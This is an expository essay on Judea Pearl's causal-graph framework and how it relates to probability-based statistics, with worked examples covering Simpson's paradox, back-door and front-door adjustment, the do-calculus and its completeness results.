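# Causal graphs or probability alone as the foundation of statistics: Judea Pearl's framework and its critics

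## Probability, statistical inference and causal graphs

Statistics is the study of how to draw conclusions from data that vary by chance. Its mathematical theory is based on probability. A statistician describes the process that produced the data with a probability distribution, then uses the data to learn about that distribution. But many of the questions people use statistics to answer are about causes. Someone who asks whether a drug works wants to know what would happen to patients if they took it, which is a different question from how often people who took it recovered.

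Since the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that the language of probability cannot express causal questions, or the knowledge needed to answer them, and that statistics therefore needs a second notation built on diagrams of arrows. The epidemiologist and statistician Sander Greenland goes further and would base both statistics and its teaching on causal networks. Some statisticians reply that probability is enough if used carefully, and others doubt how much the diagrams help with real studies. The mathematics is modest, and one small example illustrates most of it.

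### Joint and conditional probability

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their introductory textbook, work with invented data on 700 patients who could choose whether to take a new drug:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% of 87 recovered | 87% of 270 recovered |
| Women | 73% of 263 recovered | 69% of 80 recovered |
| Everyone | 78% of 350 recovered | 83% of 350 recovered |

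The drug takers did better among the men and better among the women, and worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

Z stands for sex, X for taking the drug and Y for recovery. The joint distribution P(x, y, z) gives a probability to each of the eight combinations of values. The axioms of probability require only that none of these numbers is negative, that they sum to one, and that the probability that one of several incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. When nobody interferes with the patients, the joint distribution of the measured variables is called the *observational distribution*.

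Conditional probability comes from the joint distribution by division: P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x). In a data table, conditioning amounts to filtering. To find P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the probability of recovery given that a patient took the drug, keep the 350 takers, discard everyone else, and count recoveries among those who remain, which gives 0.78. Turned round, the definition becomes a product rule, and applying it twice gives

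P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z).

The product can also begin with recovery, as P(y) P(x | y) P(z | x, y). Both products are correct for any distribution, so the order of the factors does not show which variable influences which. Two variables X and Y are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, so that P(y | x) = P(y). They are independent *given* a third variable Z if P(y | x, z) = P(y | z), which means that among cases with the same value of Z, learning X does not help predict Y.

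### What frequentist and Bayesian inference add

In practice the distribution is unknown and the statistician has only a sample from it. A *statistical model* is a set of candidate distributions, usually labelled by one or more unknown numbers called parameters. In a simple model of the 350 drug takers, each patient recovers independently with the same unknown probability θ. Since 273 of them recovered, the probability of that particular record of recoveries and failures is θ²⁷³(1 − θ)⁷⁷. As a function of θ, this expression is called the *likelihood*, and it is largest at θ = 273/350 = 0.78.

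The axioms don't determine what to conclude about θ, or even what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* treats classical and Bayesian statistics as the two major theories of method. According to the same entry, one can read P physically, as the frequency or propensity with which something occurs, or epistemically, as a degree of belief or support.

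Classical or *frequentist* inference uses the physical reading of probability. The parameter is a fixed unknown number, and probability applies to the data and to the procedures used to analyze them. Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it would err over many repetitions of the study. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions; for the drug takers, the usual procedure gives roughly 0.74 to 0.82. Hypothesis tests rest on the same idea. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as discrepant from the tested hypothesis as those observed, if that hypothesis were true. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a departure of a stated size from the hypothesis. In *Evidence in Classical Statistics*, Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson describe present-day testing as a hybrid of techniques from Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman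 and Egon Pearson, and as still the dominant form of statistical analysis.

*Bayesian* inference uses probability to express uncertainty about θ itself. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over θ, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior distribution. With a flat prior, 95% of the posterior probability for the drug takers lies in nearly the same range as the confidence interval, but the claim is now about where θ probably is. Many Bayesians justify their choice of model by *exchangeability*, the judgment that the joint distribution of a set of units stays the same when the units are relabeled. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an infinite series of yes-or-no outcomes exchangeable must assign probabilities as if θ were drawn from a prior and each outcome then independently had probability θ of being a yes. Romeijn,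 in *Inductive Logic and Statistics*, uses the theorem to connect Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic with Bayesian statistics.

Frequentists and Bayesians both add an interpretation and a model to the axioms of probability. Frequentists also add a standard for judging procedures, while Bayesians add a prior. All of these additions are still statements about probability distributions, which is what "probability-only foundations" means here. Such foundations can include any amount of subject knowledge, provided that it enters as a choice of distributions or a constraint on them. Statisticians of either school can adopt or decline causal notation, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, regards the dispute between the schools as separate from the question of causation.

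### Graphs and the factorisation of a distribution

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables and arrows in which an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, relative to the other variables in the diagram. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, so the graph is commonly called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The *parents* of a variable are those with an arrow pointing into it, and its *descendants* are those that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of this kind in the 1920s, with a linear equation behind each variable. Pearl's version does not require the equations to be linear. In Pearl's account, the firm assumptions are in the omitted arrows, because omitting an arrow rules out a direct effect, whereas drawing one allows for an effect whose size is to be determined from the data.

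A graph bears on a probability distribution through the factorisation

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

or, more briefly, the product over i of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ). In the drug example, suppose that sex affects both the choice of the drug and recovery, and that the drug affects recovery. The graph has arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, and the factorisation is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). That is just the product rule again. With an arrow between every pair of variables, the graph puts no constraint on the distribution. Now take out the arrow from Z to X, as would be right if a coin toss had decided who got the drug. The middle factor becomes P(x), and the graph implies something that data could contradict, namely that drug-taking is independent of sex.

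A graph with fewer arrows constrains the joint distribution more. An unrestricted joint distribution for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,023 free numbers. If the ten form a single line, each with only its predecessor as a parent, 19 are enough, one for the first variable and two for each of the others.

For distributions with a density of the usual kind, the factorisation is equivalent to saying that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. When the parents are the direct causes, this is the *causal Markov condition*, which says that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. One can also use the same mathematics without a causal reading, as a compact record of which variables are independent of which. The direction of an arrow may then mean very little. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, point out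 that A → B → C and A ← B → C imply exactly the same independence, that of A and C given B, so no pattern of independences in observational data can tell the two graphs apart.

### Chains, common causes and colliders

Three variables joined by two arrows form one of three patterns, and the result of conditioning on the middle variable depends on the pattern.

In a *chain*, one variable influences another through a middle variable, and conditioning on the middle variable removes the dependence between the ends. For example, an overnight frost puts ice on a road, and the ice makes cars skid: frost → ice → skid. Skids are more common after frosty nights, but if frost affects skidding only through ice, then among icy mornings the skid rate is the same whether the ice came from frost or from a burst water main. The joint probability factorises as P(frost) P(ice | frost) P(skid | ice), and dividing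 it by P(frost, ice) leaves P(skid | ice), which does not depend on frost.

When the middle variable is a *common cause*, arrows run from it to the two outer variables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use the example of hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and violent crime. Over a year the two rise and fall together. Among days of the same temperature, the association disappears, provided that nothing else links them. When the outer variables are a treatment and an outcome, the common cause is a *confounder*, and it makes their association differ from the treatment's effect on the outcome.

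A *collider* is a variable that two others cause, so an arrow from each points into it. Conditioning on a collider creates a dependence between causes that were independent. Suppose a car fails to start only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and either fault is enough to stop it. Each fault occurs on one morning in ten, independently of the other, so knowing the state of the tank doesn't help predict the state of the battery. The car fails to start on 19 mornings in 100, and on those mornings the chance of a flat battery is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If the tank turns out to be full, the battery must be flat; if the tank is empty, the chance of a flat battery drops back to 10%. Neither fault influences the other, but they are dependent on these mornings because the mornings were selected by the faults' common effect. This is called Berkson's paradox, and it also appears, more weakly,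 when one conditions on something the collider causes, such as the driver arriving late at work.

*D-separation* (the d stands for "directional") extends these three cases to graphs of any size. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if S contains the middle variable of a chain or a common cause on that path. S also blocks a path that contains a collider if neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are then independent given S in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. Inferring a separation in the graph from an independence in the data requires a further assumption, *faithfulness*, which is that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

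### From observing to intervening

Conditioning selects some of the cases that arose without outside interference. An *intervention*, which Pearl writes do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. Conditioning and intervening can give very different probabilities. A day with low ice cream sales is probably cool and so probably has little crime, but closing every ice cream shop would change neither the weather nor the crime rate. A *regime* is the condition under which data arise. Undisturbed observation is one regime and "everyone takes the drug" is another, and each has its own probability distribution.

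In a causal graph each factor P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) describes how one variable responds to its direct causes. An intervention on X replaces the process that would ordinarily have settled X and, by assumption, leaves the other processes alone. One therefore deletes the factor for X and puts in the chosen value x wherever X appears among the parents of another variable. For the drug this means striking out P(x | z), the factor that describes how men and women choose:

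- when nobody intervenes: P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z);
- under do(X = x): P(y, z | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | x, z).

The general rule, called the *truncated factorisation*, is to take the product over all variables except those set from outside. Wang and colleagues credit the epidemiologist James Robins with introducing it in 1986, as the "g-formula", before Pearl and others found it independently.

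The rule assumes that an intervention changes only its target. This assumption, called modularity or autonomy, can fail. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell observe that forcing a drug on someone with religious objections may affect recovery in ways that prescribing it does not, in which case the model has to include the extra effect explicitly. Wang and colleagues add that a treatment may change how patients report their outcomes.

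To get the effect on recovery alone, sum the last product over the values of Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

This is the *adjustment formula*. Its left side refers to a regime in which nobody may ever have collected data, and its right side contains only quantities from the observational distribution. The ordinary conditional probability looks very similar:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

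Only the weights differ. Conditioning on X = 1 weights the two sexes as they occur among drug takers, three quarters of whom are women. Adjustment weights them as they occur in the whole population, which is 49% women. Women recover less often in this example with or without the drug, and so the simple comparison counts against the drug. With the figures from the table,

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.93 × 357/700 + 0.73 × 343/700 = 0.832,

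P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.87 × 357/700 + 0.69 × 343/700 = 0.782.

If the graph is right, giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate by five percentage points compared with giving it to no one. The unadjusted rates differ by about the same amount in the opposite direction. The formula also requires some patients at each treatment level within every group, a condition statisticians call positivity. If no woman had ever taken the drug, P(y | x, z) would be undefined for women who take it.

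### When adjustment is valid

The derivation used a graph in which Z was the only parent of X. Adjusting for all the parents of X is correct in any causal graph, but some of them may be impossible to measure. Pearl's *back-door criterion* identifies other sets that will serve. A set Z satisfies the criterion, relative to a treatment X and an outcome Y, if

1. no member of Z is a descendant of X, and
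2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Paths of the second kind are the "back doors", which carry association between X and Y that is not due to any effect of X. If a set meets both conditions and positivity holds, the adjustment formula gives P(y | do(x)).

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a study in which unrecorded socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and their decision to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. The only back-door path runs from the drug through status and weight to recovery. Adjusting for weight blocks this path, so that adjustment is sufficient for estimating the drug's effect on recovery, even though weight does not influence who takes the drug.

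The first condition matters when the third variable comes after the treatment. Suppose the numbers in the table for the 700 patients stay the same, but Z is now blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug affects and which in turn affects recovery. If nothing in the graph influences who takes the drug, there are no back-door paths to block, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). The drug then lowers the overall recovery rate by roughly five percentage points. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the effect being measured.

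Colliders further complicate the choice of variables to adjust for. In another of their graphs, Z is a common cause of X and Y, while E causes both X and Z, and A causes both Y and Z. Leaving Z out fails because Z is a confounder. Adjusting for Z alone also fails because Z is a collider between E and A, and conditioning on it opens the path X ← E → Z ← A → Y. One has to adjust for Z together with E, A or both. Sometimes no set of measured variables meets the criterion, but the effect may still be computable in other ways. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for manipulating expressions that contain do, covers these in general.

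### Structural models, potential outcomes and identification

A *structural causal model* gives more detail than a graph. It has one equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved term, together with a probability distribution over the unobserved terms. For the drug example the equations are

z = f_Z(u_Z), x = f_X(z, u_X), y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y).

The functions can take any form. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the second equation with X = x and leaves the other two unchanged. If the equations contain no cycles and the unobserved terms are independent of one another, the causal Markov condition follows as a theorem. An unmeasured confounder appears in such a model as a dependence between unobserved terms. Wang and colleagues note that some authors reserve the name "structural causal model" for models whose unobserved terms are independent.

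A *potential outcome* is the value a unit's outcome would take under a stated treatment, whether or not the unit received it. Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974. Each patient has an outcome Y(1) with the drug and an outcome Y(0) without it, but only one of the two can be observed. The average causal effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the population. Researchers in this tradition usually take potential outcomes as given and state their assumptions directly about them, for example that treatment is independent of Y(0) and of Y(1) among patients with the same measured characteristics. In Pearl's theory, one derives a potential outcome by putting the patient's unobserved terms into the model, replacing the equation for the treatment X, and solving for Y.

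Potential outcomes can also express *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened to the same unit had something been different. Counterfactuals go beyond the effects of interventions, as Wang and colleagues show with an example borrowed from Jonas Peters and co-authors. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. A policy of saying tails is worth no more than a policy of saying heads, but if you had said tails on that toss, you would have been $10,000 richer.

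*Identification* means showing that the assumptions and the observational distribution together determine a causal quantity. Pearl defines a quantity as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and have the same observational distribution also give the same value for the quantity. Suppose, for example, that X and Y are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. In one model Y copies X, so setting X to 1 makes Y certain to be 1. In another a hidden coin determines both, so setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y is 1 at one half. The observational distributions are identical, so without an assumption that excludes one of the models, no sample, however large, could reveal the effect of X on Y. In the drug example, the graph supplies the necessary assumptions, and identification yields the adjustment formula. The figures 0.832 and 0.782 are then estimates from 700 patients,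 and the usual frequentist or Bayesian methods can assess their sampling error.

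## Pearl's case that probability cannot express causal knowledge

The adjustment formula gave a causal answer about the drug because it started from a causal graph. The records of the 700 patients did not contain that graph, and Pearl holds that no records of that kind could. Pearl reached this view after long practice as a Bayesian. The 2001 essay *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*, which the blog post *Beyond Bayes* (2010) quotes at length, lists the three beliefs that made Pearl a Bayesian in 1971: that it is silly to ignore what we know, that it is natural and useful to express it in probabilities, and that errors in our subjective probabilities matter less and less as observations accumulate. Thirty years later Pearl still held the first belief, doubted the second, and considered the third false in general.

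The doubt about the second belief concerns facts such as "mud does not cause rain" and "symptoms do not cause disease". Much everyday and scientific knowledge has this form. Probability can record that mud and rain go together, so that P(rain | mud) is higher than P(rain). But P(mud | rain) is also higher than P(mud), and neither inequality shows that rain is the cause. The do-operator can express the fact as P(rain | do(mud)) = P(rain), which means that making mud, for example by hosing down a footpath, does not change the chance of rain.

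Ordinary algebra cannot express the direction of causation either. In the 2009 survey, Pearl writes the severity of a symptom as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging this gives x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. Sewall Wright drew arrows beside such equations to rule out that reading.

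### The line between associational and causal concepts

Pearl calls a concept *associational* if one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and *causal* if one cannot. Correlation, regression, conditional independence and the odds ratio are associational. Effect, confounding, intervention and explanation are causal. Randomisation is also causal, because saying that a coin toss decided who got the treatment describes how the values arose.

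This definition covers only observed variables. Pearl explains, in a remark reposted by Quotables (2018), that any quantity would qualify as statistical if the definition allowed unmeasured variables. One could include both potential outcomes of every patient in the joint distribution, and the causal assumptions would then be hidden in the choice of that distribution.

Standard statistical methods estimate features of a distribution, and they work well while the conditions that produce the data stay the same. Causal questions concern what happens when those conditions change. Pearl (2007) argues in *The Mathematics of Causal Inference in Statistics* that the laws of probability do not dictate how one property of a distribution should change when someone modifies another. A complete record of how often each symptom accompanies each disease would not reveal whether suppressing a symptom cures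 the disease. Answering that question requires knowing which relationships stay fixed under the change. The truncated factorisation supplies this knowledge through the assumption that an intervention on X changes only X's own factor.

Pearl concludes that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that cannot be tested with observational data. This includes conclusions from "causal discovery" methods, which infer parts of a graph from observational data, because those methods assume faithfulness.

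Confounding is Pearl's main example of a concept that researchers have wrongly taken to be associational. A common definition calls a variable a potential confounder if it is associated with both the treatment and the outcome. But a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome also fits this definition, and it is not a confounder. Pearl adds that the definition cannot be repaired, because if features of the data were enough to identify the confounders, one could adjust for them and reach a causal conclusion without any causal assumption. This argument relies on the principle it is meant to illustrate, that causal conclusions require causal assumptions, so the principle needs a separate proof. Two causal models that imply the same observable probabilities but different values for an effect would be enough to prove it.

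### One table, several graphs

The following invented figures describe 1,000 people. X is a treatment, Y is recovery and Z is a third yes-or-no variable. The proportions exactly match those of a very large population, so sampling error can be ignored.

| | Treated (X = 1) | Untreated (X = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 200 of 400 recovered (50%) | 40 of 100 recovered (40%) |
| Z = 0 | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) | 320 of 400 recovered (80%) |
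| Everyone | 290 of 500 recovered (58%) | 360 of 500 recovered (72%) |

At each value of Z the treated recover more often, by 10 percentage points. Overall they recover less often, by 14 points.

Suppose first that Z is severe illness before treatment, and that doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Z is then a common cause of X and Y. Half the population is severely ill, so the adjustment formula gives

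P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70,

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.10.

Suppose instead that Z is a complication that the treatment can bring on, and that nothing in the graph influences who gets treated. Z then lies between X and Y. There is no back-door path, so the effect is the difference in recovery between the treated and the untreated, 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14. The treatment still raises recovery by 0.10 when Z is held at either value, but it also raises the share of people with the complication from 20% to 80%. The complication lowers recovery by 0.40, so the increase in complications lowers it by 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the total effect is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14.

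The first graph factorises the joint distribution as P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), and the second as P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z). With these figures, both products give the same eight joint probabilities. Each graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence that data could contradict, however many patients are observed. The table therefore does not determine the effect of X on Y. The causal hierarchy theorem later extended this conclusion to nearly all causal models.

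The date of Z, which the table omits, separates the two graphs. If Z was present before the treatment, the treatment did not cause it, and if Z arose afterwards, it did not influence who was treated. But the date is decisive here only because the choice was between these two graphs. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, gives another graph, in which one unmeasured variable affects both X and Z, and a second affects both Z and Y. Z can come before the treatment in this graph, but adjusting for it is still a mistake because Z is a collider. This graph can also generate the same table, and the effect is then −0.14. Knowing the order of events rules out some graphs, but choosing among the rest still requires causal assumptions.

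The table also shows why the third Bayesian belief is wrong. Suppose an analyst gives the common-cause graph and the complication graph equal prior probability, with the same prior over the eight joint probabilities under each. Enough data will settle the joint probabilities, but no amount will move the two graphs from even odds. The analyst's expected effect will settle at 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.14 = −0.02, while that of a colleague who started with 90% on the common-cause graph will settle at about +0.08. Pearl makes the general point that the influence of a prior on statistical parameters tends to shrink as the sample grows, but the influence of a causal assumption does not. The same problem arises in Bayesian inference for any quantity that the data fail to identify, so it is not an argument against Bayesian inference as such. It does mean that more of the same data cannot replace the causal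 judgment.

### Simpson's paradox

The table, like the drug data, is an example of Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, Karl Pearson described it in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, but it took its name from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. Pearl notes that all three described associations that vanish when one combines the groups. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described a full reversal in 1934, and Colin Blyth first called it a paradox in 1972.

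Simpson had already noticed that the sensible answer sometimes comes from the separate groups and sometimes from the combined table. In one of Simpson's 1951 examples, a treatment is associated with better survival among males and among females, but the association disappears in the combined table. Simpson thought it absurd to reject such a treatment. In another example, a pack of cards is divided so that two unrelated features become associated within each part, and there Simpson preferred the combined table. The word "causal" does not appear in the paper. In 1981, Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick explained the difference between the two kinds of case by exchangeability instead of causation.

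Pearl first separates how the reversal arises arithmetically from why it surprises people. It arises because the overall rates for the treated and untreated groups weight the values of Z differently. In the drug data, 80% of the treated have Z = 1, compared with 20% of the untreated. If Z were equally common in both groups, no reversal could occur.

The surprise comes from reading the percentages as effects, since it seems impossible that a drug could help men, help women and harm people in general. Pearl proves that this is impossible if the drug does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. His "sure-thing" theorem states that, under this condition, an action that raises the probability of an event in every subgroup also raises it in the whole population. With the sizes fixed, the probabilities under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) are averages of the subgroup probabilities with the same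 weights, so an increase in every subgroup must increase the average. The condition holds when Z is severity before treatment, so the treatment does help overall, and the worse recovery rate among the treated is only an association. If Z is a complication, the condition fails because the treatment moves people from one subgroup to the other.

Pearl infers from this that human intuition follows causal logic and that people tend to mistake associations for effects. Dong, Cai and Zhao think the distinction between the reversal and the paradox is well motivated, but find it somewhat ad hoc to require the paradox to be causal. They have a point about the psychology, because the theorem explains why someone who reads the table causally would be astonished, but other readers may just expect a pattern found in every subgroup to hold in the combined average. Their objection does not extend to the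 choice between the separate and the combined rows, where the two graphs lead to opposite answers.

Pearl proposes a guessing game to show that the back-door criterion leads to the correct choice. A challenger invents a story about how the data arose, sets the numbers so that a reversal occurs, and tells an analyst the story but not the numbers. The analyst draws the graph and decides which rows to trust. A simulated randomised trial then reveals the true effect. An analyst who has drawn the right graph will win whatever the numbers are. Outside the game nobody supplies the story, and the data don't show when to stop adjusting for further variables, which can reverse the answer again. In one of Pearl's examples, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income.

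### The do-calculus

Pearl's framework goes beyond the warning that correlation is not causation. It shows that data underdetermine effects, and it also provides a method for finding out what a given set of assumptions allows one to compute. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, introduces the method with an agricultural problem from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate their soil to control eelworms and so increase their oat crop. They insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and they base the choice on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. That population is also related to this year's population of birds, which eat the surviving worms.

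Researchers can count the worms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season, but no set of these counts meets the back-door criterion. The end-of-season count is needed to block a path through the birds, yet the criterion excludes it because the fumigant affects it. Pearl still derives a formula for the fumigant's total effect on yield using only the fumigation records, the three counts and the yields. The diagram also shows that this formula would remain valid if a hidden factor affected both the yield and the count just after treatment, but that the effect would be impossible to estimate if a hidden factor affected both the yield and the end-of-season count.

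Such derivations use the three rules of the do-calculus. If applying the rules repeatedly removes every do, the resulting expression can be computed from the observational distribution. In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables, and each rule applies if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph with certain arrows deleted.

1. **Dropping an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X.
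2. **Exchanging an action for an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). Delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. **Dropping an action:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X, and then the arrows into those members of Z from which one can no longer reach any member of W by following arrows forward.

Rule 1 is ordinary d-separation applied to the graph after the intervention on X. For rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths between Z and Y. If all of these are blocked, Y has the same distribution whether Z is observed to take a value or set to it. For rule 3, when W is empty, deleting the arrows into Z leaves only the paths along which an intervention on Z could act. The complication about W arises because observing an effect of Z gives information about Z's causes.

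The mud and rain example needs only rule 3. Its graph is rain → mud. Deleting the arrow into mud leaves the two variables unconnected, so P(rain | do(mud)) = P(rain). The missing arrow from mud to rain represents the everyday fact that mud does not cause rain, and rule 3 turns that fact into an equation.

### The front-door formula

The best-known result of this kind concerns smoking. In the mid-twentieth century some statisticians, including Ronald Fisher, suggested that a genotype might both create a craving for nicotine and cause lung cancer, which would explain the association between smoking and cancer even if smoking were harmless. Let X be smoking, Y lung cancer and U the genotype, with arrows U → X and U → Y. Adjusting for U would remove the confounding, but nobody has measured it. Pearl adds a measured variable Z, the amount of tar in the lungs, and assumes that smoking affects cancer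 only through tar (X → Z → Y).

Tar does not meet the back-door criterion, since it is an effect of smoking. It does meet the *front-door criterion*, which has three conditions: Z lies on every directed path from X to Y, there is no open back-door path from X to Z, and X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y. The derivation begins with an identity that holds in any probability distribution:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

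The remaining steps remove the do from each factor.

1. P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by rule 2. With the arrow out of X deleted, the only path from X to Z is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collider Y blocks it.
2. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by rule 2 read from right to left. With the arrows into X and out of Z deleted, no path joins Z to Y.
3. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by rule 3. With the arrows into X and into Z deleted, no path joins X to Y.
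4. P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(z), x′) P(x′ | do(z)), by the laws of probability, where x′ runs over all the values of X.
5. P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by rule 3. With the arrow into Z deleted, the only path from Z to X runs through the collider Y.
6. P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′), by rule 2. With the arrow out of Z deleted, the only path from Z to Y is Z ← X ← U → Y, and X blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives

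P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The formula does not include U and requires no information about how many genotypes there are or how they act. It combines two effects that one can estimate separately: the effect of smoking on tar, which nothing confounds, and the effect of tar on cancer, after adjusting for smoking.

The table of 1,000 people can be read this way as well. Suppose that X affects Y only through Z and that an unmeasured U affects both X and Y. The inner sum gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45 when one sets Z to 1, and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.85 when one sets Z to 0. Then

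P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.53,

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.77.

The effect is −0.24. Under the complication graph it was −0.14, because there the treated patients' 10-point advantage at each value of Z was a direct benefit of the treatment. Here that advantage is due to U, so the treatment's only effect is the harm through Z.

Any joint distribution of smoking, tar and cancer is compatible with the front-door graph, so data on these three variables alone cannot reveal an error in it. The graph's assumptions are also demanding, and the formula would give the wrong answer if smoking caused cancer by a route that bypassed tar, or if the genotype affected how much tar stayed in the lungs. The formula also needs data on every combination of smoking and tar, including non-smokers with heavy tar deposits. Pearl presents the example as showing what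 follows if one believes the diagram.

### What the completeness theorems prove

An analyst who fails to remove the do with these rules may have missed a derivation. In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, and separately Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, proved that the calculus is *complete*, meaning that whenever the graph and the observational distribution determine P(y | do(x)), the rules and the ordinary laws of probability can reduce it to an expression without do. When no such reduction exists, two structural causal models can fit the graph and generate the same observational distribution but imply different effects of x on y. Algorithms can determine which case applies, so the analyst does not have to search for a derivation by hand.

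A simpler test, which Pearl credits to earlier work with Jin Tian, covers many cases. One removes every variable that is not an ancestor of Y, and the effect of X on Y is identifiable if every path between X and any child of X then contains an arrow out of a measured variable. The smoking graph passes because smoking's only child is tar, and the two paths between them are X → Z, with an arrow out of X, and X ← U → Y ← Z, with an arrow out of Z. If one removes tar from the graph and draws the arrow X → Y directly, the test fails because the path X ← U → Y has arrows only out of the unmeasured U. The effect is in fact unidentifiable in this graph. The earlier pair of models proves this, since both fit the graph and make X and Y always agree, but Y copies X in one and a hidden coin sets both in the other.

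Pearl reports that Shpitser and Pearl extended the condition in 2007 from the effects of interventions to counterfactual expressions in general. These theorems are useful to an analyst mostly when they show that an effect is not identifiable. In that case, no statistical technique can extract the effect from observational data on these variables under these assumptions, so the analyst has to measure something else, run an experiment or assume more.

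The qualification "under these assumptions" matters because the theorems concern graphs with no restriction on the form of the equations. An *instrument* is a variable that influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. When one is available, the graph and the data alone generally yield only upper and lower bounds on the effect. If all the equations are linear, and the instrument does shift the treatment, the same data determine the effect exactly. Completeness also has no bearing on whether the graph is true.

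### Three claims in one argument

Pearl's case contains three separate claims. The first is that one typically needs a causal model in addition to data. The second is that the model's assumptions need a notation of their own, and the third is that a graph is the best way to represent the model. Halpern attributes the first and third to Pearl in a review of *The Book of Why*, Pearl's popular book with Dana Mackenzie. The claims have different support, and someone can accept the first without the others.

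**Causal conclusions need causal assumptions.** The table of 1,000 people shows this for observational data, since the same probabilities are compatible with effects of +0.10, −0.14 and −0.24. Randomised experiments are a partial exception in practice, but saying that an experimenter randomised the treatment is itself a claim about what caused the treatment. Pearl's definition of "causal" is too broad. It covers every relationship that cannot be defined from the observational distribution, which makes "Z happened before X" a causal statement. His argument does not need so broad a definition, because knowing when Z happened determined the effect only for someone who had already narrowed the choice to two causal graphs.

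**The assumptions need a new notation.** Pearl observes that in most of the statistical literature before 2000, causal claims appeared in the text and rarely in the mathematics. David Cox's 1958 book on experiments, for instance, stated in plain English that the treatment must not affect a variable used for adjustment. Readers can understand this requirement, but they can't use it as a premise in a theorem until someone expresses it in symbols.

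Pearl accepts three notations as causal: arrows, the do-operator, and the subscripts or parentheses of potential outcomes. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) and P(Y(x) = y) are the same quantity. A statistician who writes Y(1) and Y(0) therefore meets Pearl's demand for causal notation without drawing a graph.

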